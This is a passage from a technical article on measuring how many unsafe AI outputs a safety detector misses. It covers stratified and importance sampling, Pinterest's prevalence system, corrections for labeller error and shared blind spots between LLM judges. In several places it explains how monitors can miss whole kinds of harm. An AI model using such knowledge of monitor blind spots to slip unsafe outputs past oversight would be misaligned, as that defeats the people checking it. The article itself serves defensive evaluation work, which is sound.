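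Putting nearly all the labels in the unflagged pool makes the precision estimate worse, because precision is calculated only from flagged outputs. With 10,000 labels and a one-to-300 split, the team would label just 33 flagged outputs, and a precision estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of 17 percentage points. Webber warns that even a 20:80 split makes precision hard to estimate accurately. When positives are rare, Shang and colleagues suggest giving the flagged pool somewhat more than its optimal share, because this makes the precision estimate much more accurate and the recall estimate only slightly less accurate.

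For a safety detector with 2,000 flags, a large labelling budget mostly removes the conflict between measuring precision and looking for misses. Reading all the flagged outputs gives the exact precision and adds less than 1% to the 270,000 labels needed to claim 90% recall. With only 3,000 labels in total, reading them all would leave 1,000 for the unflagged pool, and finding no misses there would show only that recall is at least 3%. A team with that budget might instead label 200 flagged outputs, which gives the precision to within about seven points, and use the other 2,800 labels to look for misses.

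The team should mix the flagged and unflagged samples before labelling them. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post from an association of e-discovery specialists, warns of bias when reviewers know that every document they see was originally judged irrelevant.

### Certifying recall in legal review

Lewis and colleagues note that courts have sanctioned parties for missing their stated search targets. Their own rule for certifying recall uses a random sample that does not separate the flagged and unflagged pools, and reviewers continue until they have found a preset number of the relevant documents in it. To show 80% recall with 95% confidence, the review must find 14 of 14, 28 of 30, or 135 of 158 relevant documents in the sample.

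A larger sample allows the review to stop earlier. With 14 documents, the review has to continue until it finds all of them, and the last may be near the very end of the collection. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of nine topics, 100 times for each sample size. For one topic of medium difficulty, the most laborious review took 14 times as much work with 14 sampled documents as with 30.

A safety team could use the rule to set a detector's threshold, lowering it until the detector flags 28 of 30 sampled positives. With more positives, the threshold could usually be higher, which would mean fewer false alarms. But finding each positive requires labelling many negatives. For the topic "Algeria", where 0.24% of documents were relevant, Lewis and colleagues calculate that the sample contained about 410 irrelevant documents for every relevant one. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a sample would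 contain about 10,000 safe outputs for every unsafe one.

Grossman and Cormack doubt that anyone should try to measure the recall of a single legal review precisely. They argue that researchers developed recall to compare search methods under controlled conditions, and that a team should choose a method that has already performed well in such comparisons. This is reasonable where methods perform similarly from one collection to the next, but the argument is weaker for safety detectors, because the agent-hijack detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested did no better than chance when moved from one set of sessions to another. A team that cannot rely on earlier comparisons has to look for misses in its own traffic, even if it can label only enough outputs to reveal a very bad detector.

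## Using the detector's scores to choose what to label

Sampling the flagged and unflagged pools separately does not use the detector's scores. An unflagged output that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be unsafe than one that scored near zero. A team can label a larger share of the higher-scoring unflagged outputs to find more misses for the same effort, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

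### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

Stratified sampling by score divides the outputs into score bands, called strata, and draws a random sample from each band at its own rate. Importance sampling gives every output its own chance of selection, usually calculated from its score. The correction is the same in both cases: each labelled output gets a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection. Let w be that weight, y = 1 if the labeller finds the output unsafe and 0 otherwise, and f = 1 if the detector flagged it and 0 otherwise. Then

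$$\text{recall}=\frac{\sum w\,y\,f}{\sum w\,y}$$

The numerator estimates how many unsafe outputs the detector flagged, and the denominator estimates how many there are in total.

Suppose a team's labelled sample contains five unsafe outputs:

| Unsafe outputs found | Flagged? | Chance of selection | Weight of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Yes | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 1 | No | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| 1 | No | 1 in 10 | 10 |

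The three flagged outputs stand for 6, and all five stand for 6 + 4 + 10 = 20, so the estimated recall is 6/20, or 30%. Without the weights, it would be 3/5, or 60%.

The weights work because an output with a 1-in-10 chance of selection appears in a tenth of all possible samples and counts as ten outputs when it is selected, so on average it counts once. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson method. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses the same weights to calibrate a safety detector on a sample whose make-up differs from the real data's. Every output must have some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a group the team never samples.

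### How strongly to favour the likelier outputs

Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, use a formula for the draw rates that give the smallest variance in large samples. For recall it becomes very simple. If an output has probability p of being unsafe and the detector's recall is R, the best rate is proportional to

$$R\sqrt{p}\ \text{ if unflagged} \qquad (1-R)\sqrt{p}\ \text{ if flagged}$$

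If the detector's recall is 90%, the team should draw an unflagged output nine times as often as a flagged one that is equally likely to be unsafe.

The square root limits how much the sample should favour likely positives. In the ten-million-output example, suppose the detector missed 111 unsafe outputs: 100 among the 50,000 with middling scores and 11 among the other 9,948,000 unflagged outputs, which have low scores. An output in the middling group is about 1,800 times as likely to be unsafe as one in the low group, but under the formula it is only 43 times as likely to be drawn. The low group still gets 82% of the labels because it is 199 times larger. The table compares four ways to divide 20,000 labels between the two groups.

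| Draw rate | Labels in middling band | Labels in low group | Standard error of the number of misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all outputs | 100 | 19,900 | 236 |
| Proportional to p | 18,000 | 2,000 | 236 |
| Half the labels to each group | 10,000 | 10,000 | 107 |
| Proportional to √p | 3,500 | 16,500 | 90 |

Drawing in proportion to p is no better than drawing at random, because it leaves so few labels for the low group that each miss found there would count as about 5,000, which cancels the gain from the middling band. In *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion for a related task, choosing a score threshold that meets a recall target. They sample in proportion to the square root of the score instead. One of their uses was finding hummingbirds in about nine months of video, where fewer than 0.1% of frames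 show one.

A team does not know the true probability p, so it has to use the detector's score instead. Liskowski and Schmaus (2026) point out in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* that scores are often a poor guide to p, and that square-root weights are then no longer optimal. Kang and colleagues warn that importance sampling gives a larger variance than uniform random sampling if the scores are unrelated to the true labels, so they draw part of the sample uniformly at random.

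### Adapting the sample as labels arrive

A team can also correct the scores as it goes along. Marchant and Rubinstein designed OASIS in 2017 for entity resolution, the task of finding records in two databases that describe the same thing. It resembles matching news articles, because nearly all possible pairs are non-matches. OASIS works as follows:

1. Sort the pairs into bands by similarity score (30 to 60 bands suited most of their datasets).
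2. Guess the share of matches in each band from its average score.
3. Compute the draw rates from these guesses, draw a pair and label it.
4. Update the guess for that band and the estimate of performance, then return to step 3.

The optimal rates can fall to zero in a band that seems to contain no matches, so any matches there would never be found. OASIS prevents this by drawing a small fraction of pairs (0.1% in the experiments) uniformly from the whole pool. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the estimate then converges to the true value as the number of labels grows.

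That guarantee is of little use at realistic sample sizes. With 20,000 labels for ten million outputs, 0.1% of the labels is only 20 uniform draws. If the algorithm otherwise excluded low-scoring outputs, a single unsafe low-scoring output among those 20 would count as 500,000 misses.

On five record-matching datasets, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods to produce equally accurate estimates. *Needle in a Haystack*, a later paper by the same authors, extends the approach to measures that OASIS did not support, such as accuracy and whole precision-recall curves. The newer method also arranges the bands in a tree, so a label in one band improves the estimates for neighbouring bands.

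Marchant and Rubinstein tested the newer method on seven datasets: four from record matching, and one each on insurance claims, card fraud and the sentiment of tweets. The datasets had between about one and 3,381 negatives per positive. All the labels already existed, so the researchers hid them, revealed each one when a sampling method selected its item, and ran every experiment 1,000 times.

On abt-buy, a set of 53,753 pairs of product listings with about 50 true matches, random and stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of methods that favour likely matches, which corresponds to a typical error about three times as large. The error was measured on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so the result for recall alone could differ. The stratified method sampled each score band in proportion to its size, so its poor result is not evidence against stratified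 sampling that draws likely positives at higher rates. The adaptive method was best or joint best on all but one of the seven datasets, and had no real advantage on the tweets dataset, where the classes are balanced.

Their theory also gives the smallest variance that such a method could reach for recall, even if it knew where every positive was. With N draws it is

$$\frac{4R^2(1-R)^2}{N}$$

For a recall of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, N is about 50, whereas simple random sampling needs 1.4 million labels at a prevalence of 0.01%. Nearly all of this difference comes from not knowing which outputs are positive, so the possible reduction in labelling depends on how well the scores predict this.

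In practice, the benefit varies widely. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compared several designs on six datasets by how well each estimated a classifier's overall error rate. On images of handwritten digits, the adaptive method from *Needle in a Haystack* reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 10 to 13 relative to random sampling. On a small breast-cancer dataset, ordinary importance sampling was no better than random sampling, while the paper's own design, which applies importance sampling within strata, improved on random sampling by a factor of 1.65. On a proprietary dataset with errors in 0.44% of cases, the paper's design improved on random sampling by a factor of 6.3 with 500 labels and 4.5 with 2,500.

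### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Dobi and colleagues give each item that users viewed that day the sampling weight

$$C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma}+\epsilon)$$

where C is the number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The chance that any single draw picks an item is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly the sample favours widely seen and high-scoring items, and both are 1 in production. The small constant ε keeps every item selectable, however low its score. Items without a score receive a stand-in, such as the day's median. A language model then labels the sample, and the estimate weights each label by the inverse of its draw probability.

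In three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone. More positives do not always make the estimate better, because a few labels may end up with enormous weights. The system therefore tracks an effective sample size:

$$\frac{\left(\sum a\right)^2}{\sum a^2}$$

where a is the weight that each labelled item carries in the estimate. If 99 labels have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 3.9, not 100.

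To set up the system for a new policy, a team first calculates the minimum effective sample size it needs to detect the smallest weekly change of interest. It starts with ν = 1 and ε below the lowest observed score, and runs pilots for a few days with γ = 0 and γ = 1. It then raises γ only until the sample contains enough positives, while keeping the effective sample size above the minimum.

Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest adequate γ, and their simulation shows why. They sampled 10,000 items to label from a pool of 300,000, of which 0.5% were positive. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%. With γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were positive, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1 because the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels. When they kept γ at 1 and made the scores less informative, the estimate stayed unbiased but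 the interval widened by up to 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed despite the wider interval, so a team has to check the number of positives as well.

This system measures prevalence. To estimate a detector's recall, a team would also have to record whether the detector flagged each sampled item and use the recall formula above. With Pinterest's weights, which count views, the result would be the share of harmful views that the detector caught. A safety team that wants to count every output once can set C to 1.

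*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion system at Pinterest that reuses the labels. The system estimates the share of positives in each score band once, from the daily samples, and applies these shares to any group of users whose score distribution is known. This takes no new labels, but it assumes that each band has the same share of positives in every group. In about 300 audits, the system's 95% interval contained the estimate from fresh labels 92% of the time.

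One of their experiments suggests where the assumption can fail. Pinterest filtered out high-scoring items in two categories. Prevalence estimates based on the score bands fell by 27% and 36%, but estimates from fresh labels fell by only 19% and 24%. Sampling error could explain part of the gap, but a team should still be wary of judging a filter by the scores it uses.

### Misses with low scores

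All of these designs work best when unsafe outputs get at least moderate scores. But a detector may give very low scores to a kind of harm that was absent from its training data, and a sample chosen using those scores will then rarely include that harm.

Suppose the team in the running example doesn't know where the 111 misses are. It reads the flagged pool and labels 10,000 outputs in each of the two unflagged groups. In the middling band it finds about 20 unsafe outputs, each of which counts as five, so it estimates 100 misses there. In the low group it has a 99% chance of finding none. Its estimate of recall is then

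$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000+100+0}\approx 91\%$$

which is very close to the true 90%. The usual normal-approximation interval runs from about 88% to 94%.

That interval is far too narrow, because the formula sets the number of misses in the low group to exactly zero when the sample there contains no positives. By the rule of three, finding none in 10,000 labels is consistent with up to about 3,000 misses among 9,948,000 outputs. The lower limit for recall is therefore 1,000/4,100, or about 24%, and it falls to 21% if the team also allows for sampling error in the middling band. If the low group contained 1,000 misses, recall would be 48%, but the team would have a 37% chance of finding none of them and estimating 91%.

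If the low-group sample contains one unsafe output, that output counts as 995 misses and the estimate drops from 91% to 48%. The 21 misses found then have an effective sample size of 1.2 by Pinterest's formula.

Using the scores made the guaranteed limit worse. If the team had spread the same 20,000 labels at random over all the unflagged outputs, it would most likely have found no misses and could have claimed a recall of at least 40%. The guarantee depends mainly on how many low-scoring outputs the team labels, and the score-guided design halves that number. In return, the team gets a much better estimate of the misses in the middling band and about 20 real examples to learn from.

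The problem is much smaller when the low-scoring group is small. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police reports of road crashes. The researchers checked only 25 of the reports that the model gave a probability below 0.30. Their weighted counts were 5,304.9 true positives and 4.9 misses, which gives a recall of 99.9%. Finding no misses in 25 reports would still allow a miss rate of 11% in this group. But the weights imply that the group held at most about 1,500 reports, so that rate would mean roughly 170 misses, and recall would still be at least about 97%. In the running example, however, the low-scoring group has almost 10,000 outputs for every unsafe output that the detector caught.

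It is usually plausible that the share of unsafe outputs falls as the score falls, but assuming this helps very little here. The middling band has a rate of 0.2%, so the assumption limits the low group to about 20,000 misses, and the labels already limit it to 3,000.

### Asking a second detector

Another option is to score the low group with a second detector that works differently. Suppose it picks out the 50,000 most suspicious outputs in that group, and the team labels 10,000 of these and finds nothing unsafe. This suggests that at most about 15 of the 50,000 are unsafe. How much the team can conclude about the rest of the low group depends on how many of the group's unsafe outputs the second detector would pick out.

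| Assumed share of low-scoring misses that the second detector picks out | Low-scoring misses still possible | Recall is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 30 | 88% |
| 10% | 150 | 80% |
| 1% | 1,500 | 38% |

Even a weak second detector would help a lot if the team knew that it caught at least a tenth of these misses. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the second would catch about the same share of these misses as of the unsafe outputs that the first detector caught, and the team could estimate the share from those outputs. Methods that estimate the total number of positives from the overlap of two detectors also assume independence. But outputs that the first detector scored very low may be hard for any detector, so the second may catch a smaller share of them.

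Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they come from the same developer or are both accurate overall. Using models from different developers does not remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

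A second detector can help even if its errors are correlated with the first one's, because it only has to give a high score to some of what the first one missed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%). But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, and legal questions and forecasts are only indirect evidence about safety detectors. Still, this suggests that a team with several detectors should sample heavily from the outputs that any of them scores highly, rather than average their scores.

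Whatever detectors it uses, a team still needs to label a random sample of the outputs that all of them score low, which it can do over time. If the running example describes one day's traffic, labelling 10,000 low-scoring outputs a day for 30 days without finding a miss would put an upper bound of about 100 a day on the average number of low-scoring misses. If the middling band contained another 100 misses a day, recall over the month would be at least 83%. The average could hide a new kind of harm that appeared only in the last few days. The plan also requires 300,000 labels a month for the low-scoring group alone, which is hardly practical unless a language model does most of the labelling, as at Pinterest.

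## When the labellers are wrong

Every calculation so far has assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose the detector in the running example missed 111 unsafe outputs, so its recall is 90%, and a team checks it by labelling 270,000 random unflagged outputs. The sample contains about three real misses. If the team wrongly labels 0.1% of safe outputs as unsafe, it also adds about 270 false misses. Scaling the 273 apparent misses up to the whole unflagged pool gives about 10,100, and the detector's recall appears to be 9%.

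| Share of safe outputs wrongly called unsafe | Apparent recall if true recall is 90% | Apparent recall if true recall is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 83% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 47% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

Even when a labeller is right about 99.9% of safe outputs, the labels barely distinguish a good detector from a terrible one. To keep the good detector's apparent recall above 80%, the labeller could mistakenly label at most one in about 72,000 safe outputs as unsafe. Webber warned of this problem in legal searches, where even a low false positive rate can drastically inflate the estimated number of relevant documents.

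Labelling errors are less of a threat to the news-matching validation because its positives are more common. Even so, if labellers wrongly marked one unrelated pair in 2,000 as a match, those errors alone would produce all ten of the program's apparent misses.

### Subtracting the expected false alarms

If the team knows how often the labeller errs, it can try to correct for it. Let r be the labeller's own recall, f the labeller's false positive rate, and π the true prevalence in the pool. The measured prevalence is then

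$$m=r\pi+f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\pi=\frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

Suppose 5% of outputs are unsafe, and the labeller catches 90% of them but also marks 2% of the safe outputs as unsafe. The measured prevalence is then 6.4%, and the correction recovers the true 5%, since (6.4 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.05. If the team had overestimated the false positive rate f at 2.5%, the corrected estimate would be 4.5%, which is still usable.

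The correction behaves very differently when f is close to the measured prevalence, m. In the running example, the labeller calls 273 of 270,000 unflagged outputs unsafe, so m is 0.1011%. If the labeller misses no unsafe outputs, the corrected estimate depends on f as follows.

| False positive rate used in the correction | Corrected number of misses | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09% | 1,110 | 47% |
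| 0.10% (the true value) | 111 | 90% |
| 0.11% | −890 | impossible |

The team has to estimate f by checking the labeller on outputs known to be safe. If it checks 10,000 and finds ten false alarms, the Clopper–Pearson interval for f runs from 0.048% to 0.184%. Across that interval, the estimated number of misses ranges from about 5,300 down to a negative number, which is impossible. Even if the team knew f exactly, the estimate would still be imprecise, because the correction subtracts the average number of false alarms and the actual number varies by chance. With 273 apparent misses, this variation is about ±32. Each apparent miss stands for 37 outputs in the pool, so the estimate of 111 misses has a margin of about ±1,200.

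A negative estimate at least shows that something is wrong, but many formulas replace it with zero, which here means no misses and a recall of 100%. A team should report the uncorrected and corrected figures together so readers can see when the correction has removed nearly all the estimated misses.

Another approach adjusts the pass mark instead of the measured rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α by comparing the judged rate with f + (r − f)α. To show that the detector missed no more than 111 outputs, the pass mark would be 0.1011%. The judged rate would be 0.1000% even if the detector had missed none, and no realistic sample is large enough to distinguish the two rates.

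### Pinterest's rule for when to correct

Pinterest faces this problem in its daily prevalence estimates, because a language model does the labelling. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true prevalence and the false positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the items labelled positive are false positives. At those rates, a labeller with 90% recall gives a measured prevalence about 90% too high.

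Missed violations distort a prevalence estimate much less than false alarms do. A labeller with 90% recall lowers the estimate by a tenth, however rare violations are. False alarms raise it by a proportion of roughly f/π, where f is the false-alarm rate and π is the true prevalence, and this grows without limit as π shrinks. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping recall above a set minimum. If measured prevalence suddenly rises, Pinterest doesn't trust the rise until the model has relabelled the sample and experts have reviewed the positives that contribute most to the estimate.

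Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect. This is a sensible rule for deciding when a correction is needed, but it doesn't establish that the correction will work. In the running example, f is 99% of the measured prevalence, so the rule requires a correction, but the corrected number is useless.

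To estimate r and f, Pinterest has people label a random part of the same score-weighted sample that the model labels, because error rates may differ between kinds of content. If risky or widely viewed items are harder to judge, a validation set of convenient examples gives the wrong rates for the sample the team wants to correct. When violations are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from f, so Pinterest makes its validation samples large enough to include the negatives it needs.

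### Unsafe outputs that the labeller also overlooks

A labeller can also miss unsafe outputs. Let r₁ be the labeller's recall on unsafe outputs that the detector flagged, and r₀ its recall on those that the detector missed. If the labeller makes no false alarms, a detector with true recall R appears to have

$$\text{apparent recall}=\frac{r_1R}{r_1R+r_0(1-R)}$$

If the two rates are equal, they cancel. A labeller who overlooks half of all unsafe outputs at random halves both counts and leaves the estimated recall unchanged, although the interval gets wider.

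Estimated recall can be too high when the labeller has difficulty with the same outputs as the detector. Suppose the detector flagged 1,000 unsafe outputs and missed 9,000, so its recall is 10%. The labeller recognises every unsafe output that the detector flagged but only a tenth of those it missed. A sample of 270,000 unflagged outputs contains about 243 unsafe ones, and the labeller finds 24, which gives an estimated recall of 53%.

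Rechecking the 24 would only make the team more confident, because all of them are unsafe. The other 219 unsafe outputs were labelled safe, and nobody rereads outputs with that label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the same limit. Its human labellers checked only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so they could find the judge's false alarms but not its misses.

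Shared blind spots are more dangerous than a high rate of false alarms because they make the detector look better than it is and give the team nothing to investigate. False alarms in the unflagged pool make the detector look worse than it is, but the team notices the problem because it has hundreds of supposed misses to investigate.

### Language models as labellers

Only a language model can label hundreds of thousands of outputs a day at reasonable cost, so its error rates matter. Two comparisons with human labels suggest that language models used as safety judges raise far more false alarms than they miss unsafe responses. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, the judge labelled 43 of 314 safe responses unsafe (14%) and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones (2%). *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) audited a judge running on Claude Sonnet 3.5.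 On responses by agents with a memory of earlier tasks, the judge raised 112 false alarms and missed 2 of 177 unsafe responses.

In the running example, a 14% false positive rate would produce about 1.4 million false misses. The rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower, because the *SARSteer* judge tended to react to a response's topic, and most traffic isn't about dangerous topics. But the rate would have to be thousands of times lower to be harmless here.

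The high recall in these tests may not carry over either. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The judges were not assessing safety, and run length may not have caused the difference, but a single recall figure for a judge would have been misleading.

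Several recent papers apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to language-model judges. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate r and f from a human-labelled calibration set and compute an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both that set and the main sample. They simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true accuracies, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

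Lee and colleagues also ask whether a team with a fixed number of human labels should use them to calibrate a judge or to estimate the answer directly. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, using the labels directly gave a lower variance than calibrating any of the seven judges they tried. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, calibrating the judge was better. When positives are rare and the judge misses almost none of them, their condition implies that the judge helps only if the prevalence is higher than its false positive rate. In the running example with 111 misses, the prevalence in the unflagged pool is about 90 times too low for the judge to help.

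The correction assumes that r and f are the same in the calibration set as in the data being corrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by r − f, the score that Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts. The assumption failed when Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, where r − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one calibration for both models gave a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Fiedler recommends checking that r − f is large and stable before trusting a corrected result. For rare positives, that check is necessary but not sufficient, since a labeller with r − f of 0.999 produced the impossible results above.

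Ameur and colleagues tested the same assumption on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. Correcting every agent's score with one pair of error rates left a bias of up to 0.245, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate less than 2% of the time. Having people check a random share of each agent's runs kept the bias below 0.003.

The estimator they used for this takes the prediction from the judge's label for every item and adds a correction for each item that a person checked: the difference between the person's label and the prediction, divided by the item's chance of being checked. It stays unbiased even if the judge is bad, because the team controls those chances. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human labels such a design needs. If people label a random subsample, the number can never fall below

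$$n^*(1-\rho^2)$$

where n\* is the number needed without a judge and ρ is the correlation between human labels and the values predicted from the judge's labels. With n\* = 200, ρ² = 0.7 and 2,000 judged items, 65 human labels are enough.

For rare positives, ρ² is roughly the judge's precision multiplied by its recall. In the unflagged pool of the running example, a judge with perfect recall and a 0.1% false positive rate has a precision of 1.1%, so it would reduce the human labelling needed by about 1%. For a larger reduction, people have to read a much larger share of the outputs that the judge classifies as unsafe than of the rest.

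### Second looks, panels and audits

The remedy for false alarms that takes the least work is to have an expert reread every output the first labeller marked unsafe. In the running example, the expert would reread 273 outputs, which adds 0.1% to the work. This helps less if the expert repeats many of the first labeller's false alarms.

| Share of the 270 false alarms that the expert repeats | Apparent misses left | Estimated recall |
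| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3.3 | 89% |
| 1% | 5.7 | 83% |
| 10% | 30 | 47% |

The first row assumes that the expert has the same false positive rate as the labeller and that their errors are independent. This is optimistic because the safe outputs that the first labeller marked unsafe are atypical, and some will look unsafe to anyone reading quickly.

Legal reviewers have tried this on a large scale. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, analysed the search competition whose 2009 results Webber recalculated. Law students and contract lawyers labelled the documents, the competing teams could appeal, and a senior lawyer decided each appeal. The senior lawyers overturned 1,552 of 5,386 "relevant" labels (29%) and 1,100 of 41,913 "not relevant" ones (2.6%). On one topic, 60% of the "relevant" labels were wrong. Appeals could correct errors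 in both directions, but a relevant document that the first reviewer and every team overlooked would never have reached the senior lawyer.

Using several labellers can reduce both missed unsafe outputs and false alarms. If three labellers err independently, and each finds 80% of unsafe outputs with a false positive rate of 0.1%, their majority vote finds 90% with a false positive rate of about 0.0003%. In Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three human reviewers had recall about three percentage points higher than a single reviewer's and a false positive rate 1.3 to 1.9 points lower. The single reviewers must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the safe items in one test set, which presumably contained many difficult cases. A majority vote of three language models had recall 5.0 points lower than a single human reviewer's in one policy area and 0.4 points lower in the other.

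For measuring recall, sending an expert every output that any of the three labellers calls unsafe is probably better than taking a majority vote. If the labellers' errors are independent, this would find 99% of unsafe outputs instead of 90%, and the expert would reread about 800 outputs.

The weak point is again the assumption that judges err independently. Ameur and colleagues report strong dependence between judges even on runs with the same true outcome and similar length. In their simulations, stronger dependence raised the error of a method that used three judges and no human labels from 0.009 to 0.034. With a random human audit of 10% of runs, the error stayed below 0.01.

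Only an audit of outputs that the labellers called safe can reveal errors they all share. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such audits into the labelling of 37,660 responses to risky Chinese prompts in *Who Judges the Judges?*. Three language models labelled each response. If they agreed, the label stood, but three experts still checked a random 20% of these cases without seeing the models' labels. This check matters most here, because models that make the same error agree with each other. If the models disagreed, a fourth model decided, and the experts checked 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the three-way splits.

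When unsafe outputs are rare, this kind of audit requires a lot of expert reading. Checking 20% of 270,000 labels means reading 54,000 outputs. A smaller audit can miss even a serious problem. In the example where the labeller overlooked 219 of 243 unsafe outputs, experts who checked 3,000 random "safe" labels would have a 9% chance of finding none of the 219. If they find none, the rule of three still allows up to about 10,000 misses in the unflagged pool, the same limit as if the experts had drawn 3,000 unflagged outputs themselves. The other 267,000 labels lower this limit only if the team has separate evidence that the labeller recognises the kinds of unsafe output that the detector misses.

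Finding even one unsafe output in an audit can greatly lower the estimated recall. If experts check 1% of the "safe" labels and find one unsafe output, it counts as 100 in the sample and about 3,700 in the pool, and an estimated recall of 90% falls to about 21%. The interval would be very wide, but the team would know that its labeller has a blind spot and would have an example of it.

A team with a limited budget should recheck every apparent positive, because this takes almost no time, and use the remaining expert time to recheck a random sample of "safe" labels.

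### Outputs on which experts disagree

All of these corrections assume that each output is either safe or unsafe and that a careful enough reader could tell which. Grossman and Cormack tested this for legal documents by rereading a sample of those whose labels the senior lawyers had overturned. They considered about 90% of the senior lawyers' decisions clearly right, 5% clearly wrong and only 5% arguable, although they had expected mostly borderline documents. One reviewer had marked an email about spending the morning shredding as irrelevant to a request about destroying documents.

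The experts were not fully consistent, however. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one topic. Without seeing her earlier decisions, she reviewed again the ten documents from that topic on which Cormack had disagreed or been unsure. She repeated five of her decisions, reversed three and called two arguable.

Borderline cases may be more common in safety work. Pinterest's experts find that the labeller's false alarms are rarely harmless content and mostly fall close to the policy's threshold. Yang and colleagues labelled 465 responses "disputed" and left them out when calculating recall. These were only 1.2% of all responses, but equal to 6.6% of the number labelled unsafe. Over three quarters of them came from two kinds of prompt that used encoded text, so the responses left out mostly involve one type of attack.

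Borderline outputs can affect recall disproportionately, because many of them probably score just below the detector's threshold. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs in the flagged pool are clear cases and 100 are borderline, and that the sample of 270,000 unflagged outputs contains three clear cases and ten borderline ones. Recall is 89% for the clear cases alone and 68% if borderline outputs count as unsafe. More labelling would not close this gap, because it comes from the definition of unsafe. Before labelling begins, a team should write down how it will treat borderline outputs. It should also keep them as a separate category and report recall with and without them.

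## Testing on unsafe outputs that were collected or induced

A team that cannot label enough random traffic can test its detector on unsafe outputs that someone wrote, collected from earlier incidents or induced a model to produce. It can also compare which unsafe outputs two detectors catch, or alter the model to produce unsafe outputs more often. Each method requires fewer labels but relies on an assumption about the outputs that nobody has read.

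### Recall on a constructed test set

A constructed test set consists of positives that did not come from a random sample of traffic. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) built several such sets for *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 33 detectors. One contains 1,000 harmful replies, 100 in each of ten categories such as cyberattacks and self-harm. An uncensored language model wrote the replies, a second model rephrased them, and one of the researchers checked 200. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, caught 95.8% of the replies (95% interval 94.4% to 96.9%). If 0.01% of outputs were unsafe, finding 1,000 unsafe ones in random traffic would require labelling about ten million outputs.

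The narrow interval applies only to replies like these in these proportions. If a share s of unsafe outputs belongs to each kind k, overall recall is

$$\text{recall}=\sum_k s_k R_k$$

where R is the detector's recall on that kind. Suppose a detector catches 98% of plain cases and 60% of disguised ones.

| Plain : disguised | Recall |
| --- | --- |
| 95 : 5 | 96% |
| 79 : 21 | 90% |
| 50 : 50 | 79% |
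| 20 : 80 | 68% |

A test set with 500 cases of each kind would give a recall of 79% with a margin of about two percentage points. Recall on traffic could still be 96% or 68%, and adding more test cases in the same proportions would not help. The team should therefore report the two recalls, 98% and 60%, separately.

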